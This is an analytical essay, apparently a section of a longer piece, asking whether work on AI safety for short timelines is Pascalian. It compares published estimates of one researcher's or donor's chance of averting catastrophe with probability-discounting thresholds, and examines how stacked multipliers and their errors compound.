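Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough, because the outcome is still undecided and his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. They can therefore influence these leaders through a short chain of people.

Suppose a researcher has to persuade a friend, who persuades an official, who persuades an adviser, who persuades a president. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the president's mind. If that change of mind has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, her overall chance is one in a million. If each attempt at persuasion instead has a 1% chance of success, her overall chance falls to one in 10 billion. Both cases have the same number of steps, so she can't tell from that number alone which estimate is closer to the truth.

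Her closeness to powerful people also gives her no advantage over others who are equally close, including people who want AI companies to move faster. Thornley's argument works better for someone who can skip most of the steps. One reader of his post reported that US policymakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet and often already sceptical of large technology companies. Because real routes to the people in charge exist, the argument gives good grounds for thinking that the chance is far above the stranger's "1 in a bajillion", but not for putting a number on it.

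### The chain of probabilities

A number requires three probabilities:

chance of changing the outcome = P(S) × P(C | S) × P(W | S and C)

Someone might put the chance of a short timeline at 20%, the chance that a catastrophe would then happen without their work at 50%, and the chance that their work would prevent it at 1 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that they prevent a catastrophe on a short timeline.

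Even if this person became certain that AI was coming soon and would otherwise be catastrophic, her result would rise only tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. The third probability is much harder to estimate, and reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of thousands. The difference-making test therefore depends mainly on how much one person's work achieves, although most of the public argument is about timelines and the level of danger.

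The chance that one person's work changes the outcome also depends on the timeline. It may be higher if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, but there is also less time to work on it. The 2026 post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by a first-year university student, illustrates this. The student will graduate in May 2029 and estimates about 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. If AGI arrived in 2028, a career that starts after graduation would begin too late to affect the outcome, however neglected the problem was.

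### Estimates for researchers and donors

Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, gave an early example of such a calculation, using numbers that someone in the field might believe. The example assumes a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. It also assumes that a team of five suitable researchers, working on the problem for the rest of their careers, would raise the chance of solving it by 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying by the 10% gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

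Wiblin compared this to the chance that one vote changes an election, and added that it would be completely reasonable to find the numbers too optimistic. The calculation leaves out P(C | S), the chance that an unsolved safety problem leads to catastrophe. Setting it at one half would halve the result.

The figure is also out of date. Wiblin thought the 1% plausible because five people would have increased the effort in 2015 by 20%. In a field of 2,000 people, five more increase it by only 0.25%, which is 80 times less. If their effect shrinks in proportion and the probability of AI rises from 10% to 80%, each researcher's chance of changing the outcome is 0.0006%, or about 1 in 170,000, a tenth of the original estimate. The 80% is the median expert's probability of AGI this century in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

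Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calculated the effect of a $10,000 donation. She assumes a 0.1% risk that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next 100 years, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce this risk by 1% of its value. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Since $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, the donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe is

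0.001 × 0.01 × (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 10⁻¹⁰

or 1 in 10 billion. That is tiny, but the same method gives 1 in 50 trillion for a donation to pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for one to asteroid detection.

Kosonen calls her estimate conservative. The AI experts in a survey she cites put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and recent figures from prominent people are often higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. With a risk of 10%, the donor's chance becomes 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 100 million. This is a hundred times Kosonen's figure, but it still assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If AI is a hundred times more dangerous than she assumed, the problem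 may also be harder, and the same money might remove less than 1%.

A donation of $10,000 is also much smaller than a career. $1 million might pay for several years of one researcher's work and, at the same rate, has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Two other figures are close to this rate. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) accepts paying about $100 million for work that reliably reduces existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is also 1 in 100 million for each $10,000. This standard for deciding what to fund doesn't show that any project meets it. *Introducing Impact List* presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. According to a commenter, the site's estimate for AI safety is $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk, or about 1 in 120 million for $10,000. The similarity is weak confirmation,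 because people who exchange such estimates can easily influence one another.

Estimates for individual researchers vary more. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, a forum post from April 2026, gives a best guess that the whole field has a 50% chance of achieving a 5% reduction in risk over five years. Divided among 2,500 researchers, this is an expected reduction of 1 in 100,000 each. The post's low estimate is a 1% chance of a 1% reduction, divided among 10,000 researchers over 20 years, or 1 in 100 million each. The post multiplies these reductions by all the years of life at stake, which treats them as percentage points. If the 5% is instead a share of a 10% risk, the best guess falls to 1 in a million each.

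Dividing a field's total effect by its size also gives the average effect of its members, and a newcomer probably adds less than the average. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 people would have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an older post, allows for this by assuming that the reduction in risk grows with the logarithm of the number of workers and reaches 20 percentage points at 100,000 workers. With 350 people already in the field, one more lowers the risk by

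0.2 × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005

which the post reports as 49 in a million, or about 1 in 20,000. By the same formula, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, which averages roughly 290 in a million each. The average is therefore about six times the effect of one more person. With 2,000 people in the field, the newcomer's effect falls to about 9 in a million.

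In the 2026 calculation, the student also assumes that each doubling of the field's total research effort reduces the risk by 5% in relative terms, a figure that the student says nobody has measured. Depending on how the effect of research is assumed to grow, about 1,100 researchers might together lower the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points. A new researcher adds the equivalent of 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, and the student counts only 30% of that contribution because someone else might have taken the job and done it equally well. With the default risk of 0.75%, these inputs imply a chance of roughly 1 in 54 million that the new researcher changes the outcome.

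That 0.75% was a mistake. The student attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. At 25%, the chance rises to about 1 in 1.6 million. The student now endorses the post only as showing what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other inputs may be wrong too.

| Estimate | Work | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, 2015 | One researcher's career | 1 in 17,000 |
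| Wiblin's method with a larger field and likelier AI (illustration) | One researcher's career | 1 in 170,000 |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, 350 workers | One additional career | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same formula, 2,000 workers (illustration) | One additional career | 1 in 115,000 |
| *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, best guess | One researcher, five years | 1 in 100,000 |
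| The same post, low estimate | One researcher, 20 years | 1 in 100 million |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, 25% risk (illustration) | One new researcher, 3.6 years | 1 in 1.6 million |
| The same inputs, 0.75% risk (illustration) | One new researcher, 3.6 years | 1 in 54 million |
| Kosonen, 0.1% risk | $10,000 donation | 1 in 10 billion |
| Kosonen's method, 10% risk (illustration) | $10,000 donation | 1 in 100 million |

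The estimates for researchers differ by a factor of several thousand. All of them are far above the one in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gives the mugger, but the lowest are low enough that someone could reasonably doubt whether to act on them. Each estimate covers catastrophes at any date within its writer's horizon, so only part of it applies to short timelines. For example, if a researcher's total chance of changing the outcome is 10 in a million and short timelines have 43% of the weight, about 4 in a million comes from short timelines.

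Better data are unlikely to narrow the range soon. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Michael Dickens wrote that nobody can estimate how much a donation reduces risk with anything like the rigour of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Rough estimates are possible, but readers would disagree widely about the inputs, and different inputs would give radically different results.

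### Subtracting the chance of harm

The stranger in Thornley's story either helps or does nothing. Work on AI safety can also make things worse, as a commenter on his post objected, and many people in the field think some of their colleagues' respected projects are making things worse. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as of averting one.

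*When is AI safety research harmful?* describes one way this could happen. Safety research makes AI systems better at doing what people want, so companies are more likely to deploy them. If safety is really hard, a system may still be dangerous even when its developers believe it is safe. A commenter on the student's post believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Such work would also change P(S), the first probability in the chain, because faster development makes a short timeline more likely.

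If a is the chance that someone's work averts a catastrophe and h is the chance that it causes one, the net reduction in risk is a − h. The student suggested a version in which each doubling of research effort has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. The expected reduction is then 9% − 1% = 8%, so allowing for harm makes little difference.

Less favourable assumptions matter more. According to another commenter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities uses default settings that give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. The project then has about a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the good and bad effects are equally large, harm cancels about 43% of the expected benefit. If the bad effects are more than about 2.3 times as large as the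 good ones, the project does more harm than good on average.

The chance that someone's work does harm adds to her chance of changing the outcome but reduces the expected value of the work. Someone with a 10-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and an 8-in-a-million chance of causing one has an 18-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, but lowers the risk by only 2 in a million. If the two chances were equal, her work would do no good on average, however likely it was to change the outcome.

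## Applying a probability-discounting threshold

The lowest estimates of one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe are so small that many people would rather ignore them. Probability discounting is the rule of treating every probability below some threshold as zero when making decisions. It lets Pascal refuse a mugger who promises him a huge reward in exchange for his wallet, because no reward can make up for a probability of zero. To apply the rule to work on short timelines, the researcher has to choose a threshold and decide which probability to compare with it.

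### Three thresholds

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the rule in the early eighteenth century to solve the St Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play, although she will probably win $4 or less. Bernoulli thought players should ignore the very unlikely long runs, and saw that someone would have to decide how unlikely a run must be before players can ignore it.

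Kosonen collects thresholds that later writers suggested. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. He thought nobody would worry about this difference.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a far lower threshold. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people who maximise expected value will in some situations very probably end up needlessly poor. He would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game, even if each extra dollar were worth as much to him as the last. Each outcome adds one dollar to the game's expected value, so paying $50 means counting the first 50 outcomes and ignoring the rest. His threshold is therefore between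 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹, or about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times as high as Monton's. Monton thinks people may choose their own threshold within reason, though he would call a threshold of one half irrational. Kosonen finds this freedom easier to accept for personal preferences than for ethics, where people want to know which option is actually better. This freedom also weakens the Pascalian charge, because a critic who uses Buffon's threshold to justify ignoring the researcher's chance of success can't easily show that she is wrong to count it.

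### Risks of one in a million

Gregory Lewis argues that sensible people routinely act on risks between 1 in 1,000 and one in a million. Pilots rehearse engine failures, though these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one airline flight in a million and each precaution prevents only some of those crashes. He roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking both ways carries an 8 in a million chance of injury. He concludes that nobody should call a risk of one in a million or more Pascalian. He doesn't recommend ignoring everything smaller, although 1 in 10 billion, the chance Kosonen gives to a $10,000 donation, seems "reasonably pascalian" to him.

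In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) similarly finds it difficult to think of a rule for handling small probabilities that counts against efforts to protect the long-term future without also counting against wearing seatbelts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* responds to a version of this argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. They point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody considers it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. The essay replies that fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so it is more like picking up a free lottery ticket than giving up a large sum or a career. It also treats wearing a seatbelt as a policy rather than a series of separate bets. A driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, which is above any plausible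 threshold for ignoring a risk.

This reply explains why someone can wear a seatbelt and still turn down other one-in-a-million gambles. A driver's risk on one trip is a small part of a much larger lifetime risk, but the researcher has no larger total, because Wiblin's estimate of 6 in 100,000 already covers her whole career. A donor can add some gifts together, but at Kosonen's rate, giving $10,000 a year for 40 years has about a 1 in 250 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, still far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds.

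### What each threshold removes

The table compares three probabilities from the leverage argument with the three thresholds. The 20% chance of a short timeline used earlier and the ratios are both illustrative.

| Probability | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline: 20% | Counts (2,000 times the threshold) | Counts (29,000 times) | Counts (400 trillion times) |
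| One researcher prevents a catastrophe: 6 in 100,000 | Ignored (0.6 times) | Counts (9 times) | Counts (120 billion times) |
| A $10,000 donation prevents a catastrophe: 1 in 10 billion | Ignored (a millionth) | Ignored (1/69,000) | Counts (200,000 times) |

None of the thresholds excludes short timelines themselves. Even the 1% probability that superforecasters gave them in 2022 is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Buffon's rule excludes the researcher's contribution, though a slightly more optimistic estimate would pass. Condorcet's rule counts the contribution if its probability is 6 in 100,000 but excludes it at 1 in 170,000, the estimate that allows for today's larger field. Monton's rule counts all the estimates for researchers and donors in full.

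The last two rows also assume that the threshold applies to the chance of making a difference. The simplest version of the rule, naive discounting, ignores unlikely outcomes instead. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% without the researcher's work and 9.994% with it. Both probabilities are far above every threshold, so naive discounting still counts the reduction of 6 in 100,000 from her work.

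To remove her contribution, a critic has to distinguish three states of the world: one where the catastrophe happens whatever she does, one where it doesn't happen whatever she does, and one where it depends on her. Under what Kosonen calls state discounting, the critic ignores any state with a probability below the threshold, in this case the third. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen regards the claim that one person's chance of making a difference is negligible as the strongest of three discounting arguments against prioritising the far future.

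State discounting has a serious flaw, however, because it can favour an option that is never better than the alternative. Kosonen illustrates this with two space programmes that could extend humanity's future beyond a billion years, and an unrealistically high threshold of just over 2%. Both programmes give humanity two billion years if event A happens (3%), five billion if event C happens (1%), and one billion if none of events A, B and C happens (95%). They differ only if event B happens (1%), when the first gives five billion years and the second gives two billion. The first is therefore at least as good in every case. But its total chance of five billion years is 2%, which is below the threshold, so the rule ignores the five billion years it gives in event B. The rule still counts the two billion years the second programme gives in event B, because that programme's total chance of two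 billion years is 4%, and so it ranks the second programme higher.

### How a threshold can favour short timelines

Discounting can also strengthen the leverage argument. Suppose the researcher has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe with a project designed for short timelines, and a 0.5 in 10,000 chance with one designed for long timelines. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the first project is three times as good. On Buffon's rule, the first chance counts in full and the second counts as zero, so the researcher would have to choose the short-timeline project even if the future at stake on long timelines were a million times more valuable.

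This result is sensitive to errors in the estimates. If both are double the true values, the true chances are 0.75 and 0.25 in 10,000, and Buffon's rule sets both to zero. The short-timeline project is still three times as likely to succeed, but the rule now gives her no reason to prefer it. Some defenders of discounting avoid this sudden jump by replacing the sharp cut-off with a curve that reduces small probabilities gradually. If the curve discounts smaller probabilities more heavily, though, the short-timeline project's advantage would still be more than threefold.

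Hayley Clatterbuck gives a starker example in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*. An asteroid is approaching, and someone can have one of two missile launchers for free. One has a 1 in 1 billion chance of stopping the asteroid and the other a 1 in 2 billion chance. Anyone should take the better launcher, but a threshold of 1 in 100 million rounds both chances down to zero, so the two look equally good. The obvious fix is to let small probabilities break ties. Clatterbuck asks why probabilities that are good enough for choosing between launchers shouldn't also help someone decide whether to have a launcher at all.

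Tie-breaking would restore the researcher's preference for the short-timeline project, but only if she has no alternative with a non-negligible chance of doing good. On Kosonen's figures, giving $10,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives on average. If both AI projects' chances of success are treated as zero, the donation is better than either. A threshold high enough to exclude both projects therefore gives her a reason to leave AI safety rather than to prepare for longer timelines.

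### Cutting a probability into pieces

The result of naive discounting depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 or 2028, spread evenly over the two years, the chance that it arrives on a given day is about 2.7 in 10,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. The chance for a given hour is about 1 in 88,000, which Buffon would ignore and Condorcet would not. The chance for a given minute is about 1 in 5 million, which both would ignore. Even Monton's threshold would rule out the whole 20% if one divided the two years into intervals shorter than about a sixth of a microsecond.

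Nobody would conclude from this that AI can't arrive by the end of 2028, but a defender of naive discounting needs a principled reason to use years instead of minutes. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that rules for ignoring improbable states can't avoid depending on how one divides the possibilities. Grouping outcomes by value doesn't solve the problem. As Kosonen points out, extinction on 15 February and extinction on 16 February differ slightly in value, because people would have one more day to live. They would count as separate outcomes, each with a tiny probability, even if the total risk of extinction were high.

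The researcher's own chance can be divided in the same way. If her 6 in 100,000 covers ten equally important periods in which AI might arrive, she has a 6 in a million chance of making the difference in each. Each of these chances is below Condorcet's threshold, even though her total chance is above it.

Tail discounting avoids the slicing problem by ranking an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignoring the extremes at both ends. The rule keeps an outcome if the chance of something at least as good and the chance of something at least as bad are both above the threshold. Cutting a year into minutes doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change what the rule ignores. Kosonen thinks the rule would usually keep near-term extinction, even if very unlikely, because both better and worse futures are reasonably probable.

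This repair helps the researcher more than her critics. With Buffon's threshold, tail discounting removes at most 1 in 10,000 of the probability from each end of the ranking of outcomes. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% without her work and 9.994% with it, trimming both options leaves almost the whole difference of 6 in 100,000. A critic can avoid this result by ranking the differences an action makes, compared with doing nothing, and trimming those instead. Her contribution then falls in the ignored tail, as it does with state discounting.

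Tail discounting removes some very large payoffs, such as the billions of lives that space settlement might allow, if settlement is unlikely enough. But Kosonen calculates that a $10,000 donation to AI safety would still beat one to malaria prevention if more than 25 billion people could be expected to live in the far future, because 25 billion × 1 in 10 billion = 2.5 lives. Humanity would have to last about 265 more years on average to reach that number, assuming a population of 11 billion, lives of 80 years and a constant risk of extinction. On these figures, the argument for AI safety doesn't depend on a payoff that advocates can raise without limit.

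But tail discounting leaves people open to exploitation through a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the researcher prefers a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to $1,000. Someone then changes both offers so that she gets nothing from either unless a coin lands heads. The first offer now gives her a 0.75 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is below Buffon's threshold, so she ignores it. The second still gives her an even chance of $1,000, so she pays a small fee to exchange the first offer for the second. If the coin lands heads, her original preference returns and she pays again to switch back. If it lands tails, she gets nothing and has lost the fee. Either way, she is worse off than if she had made no trades.

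Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, uses Monton's name for the rule and raises a more general problem. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, and ignoring them all would be absurd, so the rule needs a procedure for deciding which to keep. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected value theory or produces circular preferences. Someone with such preferences might favour a short-timeline project over a long-timeline one, the long-timeline project over malaria nets, and malaria nets over the short-timeline project.

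*In Defense of Timidity* proposes a more flexible threshold. In its example, the threshold is normally one in a trillion but can move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, depending on the options. It moves if two similar options fall just on either side of it, or if an option just below it has a far larger expected value. This handles many awkward cases near the threshold, but Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't escape the dilemma. Someone can still use a threshold as a rough guide to which gambles deserve attention, but not to prove that the leverage argument is irrational while her own rule has faults of this kind.

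### Rounding down when evidence runs out

Rethink Priorities suggests a different reason for ignoring small probabilities. A roulette player at an honest casino knows that each number has a 1 in 38 chance. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether a mugger has magical powers, so an estimate of one in a billion mostly reflects ignorance. Clatterbuck compares such evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. If someone's evidence is too imprecise to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, she may be entitled to treat the chance as zero. The threshold for this "epistemic rounding down" depends on how precise the evidence is.

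On this approach, the probability of a short timeline still counts, because forecasters' estimates vary widely but are mostly well above zero. A researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe is a better candidate for rounding down. The evidence behind the lowest estimates of that chance hardly shows that it is above zero.

Whether she should round it down also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the only relevant unknown is whether a missile will stop an asteroid, Clatterbuck thinks it is more cautious to use the higher estimate, since wasting a missile is much less bad than missing a chance to save humanity. The case for rounding down is stronger if a terrorist might also steal the missile and use it to push the asteroid towards Earth, because acting on poor estimates could then do harm as well as good. AI safety work resembles the second case to the extent that it could speed up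 dangerous development. If the researcher can't tell whether her net effect is positive, she has a better reason to ignore it than its size alone.

Epistemic rounding down is also more flexible when both options have tiny chances of success. Someone choosing between the launchers can take into account that one is more likely to work, even if she would normally round both chances to zero. Likewise, the researcher could have good reason to think that short-timeline work is more likely to succeed than long-timeline work, without knowing either probability. She could use that comparison to choose between projects once she has decided to work on AI safety, but it would help her much less in deciding whether AI safety is a better use of her time than preventing malaria.

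### The asteroid case

Kosonen presents a case in which ignoring small chances leads to disaster. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success, but if enough fire, one will probably hit. Suppose each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance. A billion attempts then have about a 63% chance of stopping the asteroid, and five billion have more than 99%. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires.

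Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities must accept collective difference-making to avoid this result. They should consider other people's choices and ask whether the whole group has a non-negligible chance of changing the outcome. One way to apply this is to lower the threshold until such cases no longer arise. Another is to assess everyone's choices together, so that nobody discounts if the group's chance is above the threshold.

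Kosonen thinks this rescues AI safety, because the 1 in 100,000 chance bought with $1 billion is large enough to count. That chance is above Condorcet's and Monton's thresholds but only a tenth of Buffon's. It would pass Buffon's too if the risk from AI were above 1%, instead of the 0.1% she assumes. Most people in the field think the risk is far higher than 1%, so Buffon's threshold is unlikely to exclude the group.

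Kosonen argues that if collective difference-making is implausible, discounting still leads to disaster in the asteroid case and is therefore implausible too. Critics of AI safety therefore can't rely on discounting, whether or not collective difference-making is plausible. A determined critic can reject this conclusion by accepting the disastrous result in the asteroid case. *In Defense of Timidity* takes a more moderate position: discounting may excuse individuals from prioritising the long-term future, but it doesn't excuse wealthy societies, whose contributions are large enough to count.

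Collective difference-making requires saying who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether children, animals or intelligent aliens would count. The group could include everyone engaged in a common effort, but AI safety has no clear boundary. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* asked whether the group should include the people creating the problem. The researcher might count herself among people preparing for short timelines, among all safety researchers, or among everyone who influences AI, and each group has a different chance of success.

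The threshold matters less as people group more decisions together. Another reader imagined that each of 8 billion people accepts a one-in-a-million risk of an awful experience to avoid a trivial inconvenience, because the risk is just below their threshold. About 8,000 of them would then have the experience, which everyone agrees is worse than 8 billion inconveniences. To prevent this, each person would have to consider everybody's decisions together. But if people group enough decisions, hardly any risk remains small enough to ignore, and they act much as expected value theory recommends.

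The rule also makes the right choice depend on people who may be very far away. The operator of one defence system should fire if enough others face the same decision, but not if she is alone, even though her chance of hitting the asteroid is the same in both cases. Kosonen extends the case to many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system. If the operators count only people on their own planet, nobody fires and every planet is lost. If they count everyone, an operator on Earth needs to know how many other civilisations are facing asteroids before she can decide.

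A comment on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Kosonen's argument, raises a more basic objection. The commenter sees no clear welfarist reason for an individual to give any weight to the group's chance of success. Welfarists judge actions by their effects on how well people's lives go, and an individual can choose only between her own options. The group's chance of success depends on many people acting, which she can't bring about.

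Kosonen discusses two theories that could supply a reason. Rule consequentialism recommends following the rules that would have the best consequences if people accepted them, and a rule of firing at the asteroid would have good consequences. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, including what it suggests about similar people's choices. If the researcher's decision to work on AI safety is good evidence that many others will do the same, their combined chance becomes relevant to her. The commenter doubts that these correlations are strong enough to matter, except perhaps among agents spread across a vast multiverse. Without one of these theories, the commenter's objection is strong, and the researcher has to rely on her own chance.

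### A million victims of one mugger

Kosonen argues that a million people who each pay the mugger can't add up their small chances, because those chances aren't independent. Either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't, so if Pascal's probability of one in 10 quadrillion is right, the chance that he pays anyone is still one in 10 quadrillion after a million victims have handed over their wallets. In the asteroid case, by contrast, each additional missile gives the group another chance.

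Bets on short timelines lie between these two cases. If AI takes 20 years, every project that would help only in the next three fails at once, however many people worked on them. But if AI does come soon, one team may succeed where another fails. Let s be the probability of a short timeline, r the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe on a short timeline, and N the number of people. If their chances are independent once AI comes soon, the group's chance is

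s × (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ)

For illustration, if s is 20% and r is 3 in 10,000, one person's probability is the familiar 6 in 100,000. For the mugger, s is one in 10 quadrillion and r is 1 because, if his powers are real, he keeps his promise to everyone.

| Number of people | Chance that short-timeline work prevents a catastrophe | Chance that the mugger pays anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
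| 1,000 | 5.2% | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 10,000 | 19% | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The group's chance of success can't exceed s, because everyone's success requires a short timeline. For short-timeline work that maximum is 20%, far above any of the thresholds. In the mugger's case, the first victim's chance already equals the maximum, so adding victims doesn't raise it. A shared condition therefore keeps the group below the threshold if the condition is absurdly unlikely, but need not if it is reasonably likely.

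The figures for large groups are too optimistic, since newcomers usually add less than the people before them. But a large group can reach Buffon's threshold even with much lower estimates. If each person's overall chance is only 1 in 100 million, 10,000 people have about a 1 in 10,000 chance between them, which is equal to the threshold.

Safety researchers' success may also depend on other shared conditions, such as the same technique working or the problem being solvable within three years. With a 20% chance of a short timeline, these further conditions would need a combined probability below 1 in 2,000 to bring the ceiling under Buffon's threshold. For someone who gives short timelines only a 1% chance, the combined probability would need to be below 1 in 100, which is easier to imagine for a group whose work all depends on one company and one technique.

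On most plausible estimates, the group preparing for short timelines passes the collective test, and a group preparing for longer ones should too. The threshold then rules out neither project, so the researcher's choice between chances of 1.5 and 0.5 in 10,000 again depends on a threefold difference in leverage.

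## Checking what happens when multipliers are stacked

A researcher can defend a threefold difference in leverage with a single argument, but advocates of short-timeline work usually have several and may be tempted to give each its own multiplier. Suppose someone thinks her work does three times as much good on a short timeline as on a long one because fewer people are working on the problem. She then multiplies by 3 again for each of four other reasons: the danger is greater, the easy gains remain, she knows which companies to target, and people work better on immediate problems. She now estimates that her work does 3⁵ = 243 times as much good on a short timeline.

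If she gives the short timeline a probability of 15%, one factor of 3 would give it 35% of the weight in her decision. All five give it

0.15 × 243 ÷ (0.15 × 243 + 0.85) ≈ 98%

Five factors of 3 give a scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 only about 2% of the weight, but four more would raise that to 66%. Thirteen factors in all would give a one-in-a-million scenario more than half the weight, and 34 would do the same for a scenario with the 1 in 10 quadrillion probability that Pascal gives the mugger. An advocate with enough arguments could therefore get as far as the mugger does with his outrageous promise, without ever claiming more than a factor of 3 at a time.

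### Counting one cause twice

Many of the usual reasons for thinking that work matters more if timelines are short come from the same shortage of time. If AI arrives in two years, few people will have worked on the problem, which leaves easy gains and is partly why the danger will be greater. Someone who assigns a factor of 3 each to neglectedness, tractability and risk gets a combined multiplier of 27, but she may have counted the shortage of people three times.

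For example, suppose the benefit of safety work grows with the logarithm of N, the number of people who have done it, so that one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/N. If N is 2,000 on a short timeline and 6,000 on a long one, the multiplier is 3. The logarithm already reflects people taking the easiest gains first, so a separate factor for easy gains would count them twice. If the short timeline has a probability of 15%, a multiplier of 27 gives it 83% of the weight, while the correct multiplier of 3 gives it 35%.

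She can avoid this by estimating what each reason would add if the scenarios were equal in the respects she has already counted. If the same number of people were working in both, she might say that knowing which company will build the AI makes work 1.5 times as useful. If that knowledge were equal too, she might still expect a 50% risk on the short timeline and 30% on the long one. The p(1 − p) formula then gives a factor of 0.25 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.2. The combined multiplier is 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4, which gives the short timeline 49% of the weight.

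*Timelines to what?* uses a single multiplier of 3 to cover both neglectedness and tractability, so adding a separate factor for neglectedness would count it twice. Delaney's reasons for focusing on short timelines, in *What timelines to act on*, could lead to a similar mistake. One of them, "firefighting", is that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie on unusually short timelines. This restates the point that short timelines are more dangerous, so a calculation that already has a factor for risk shouldn't add another for firefighting.

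### How errors grow in a product

Even if the five factors don't overlap, each is a guess. Suppose that for each one the researcher's median estimate is 3, and she gives about a 68% chance that the true value is between 1 and 9. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, fits this description if the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 3. When the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add up:

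σ² = 5 × (ln 3)² ≈ 6.03

The median of the product is still 243, but its mean is

243 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 243 × 20.4 ≈ 4,970

The mean is about 20 times the median because the product can exceed the median by much more than it can fall below it. Her 95% range for the total runs from about 2 to 30,000. The true multiplier has an 89% chance of being below the mean, and more than half of the mean comes from the 1% chance that the multiplier exceeds about 74,000. If she uses the mean, as expected value theory seems to require, she relies mostly on a small chance that the multiplier is enormous, even though each of the five claims she started with was modest.

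Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* finds a similar pattern in models that compare work on the far future with work on present problems. Allowing for uncertainty about the models' inputs strengthens the expected-value case for far-future work, but makes it more dependent on small probabilities of extreme outcomes.

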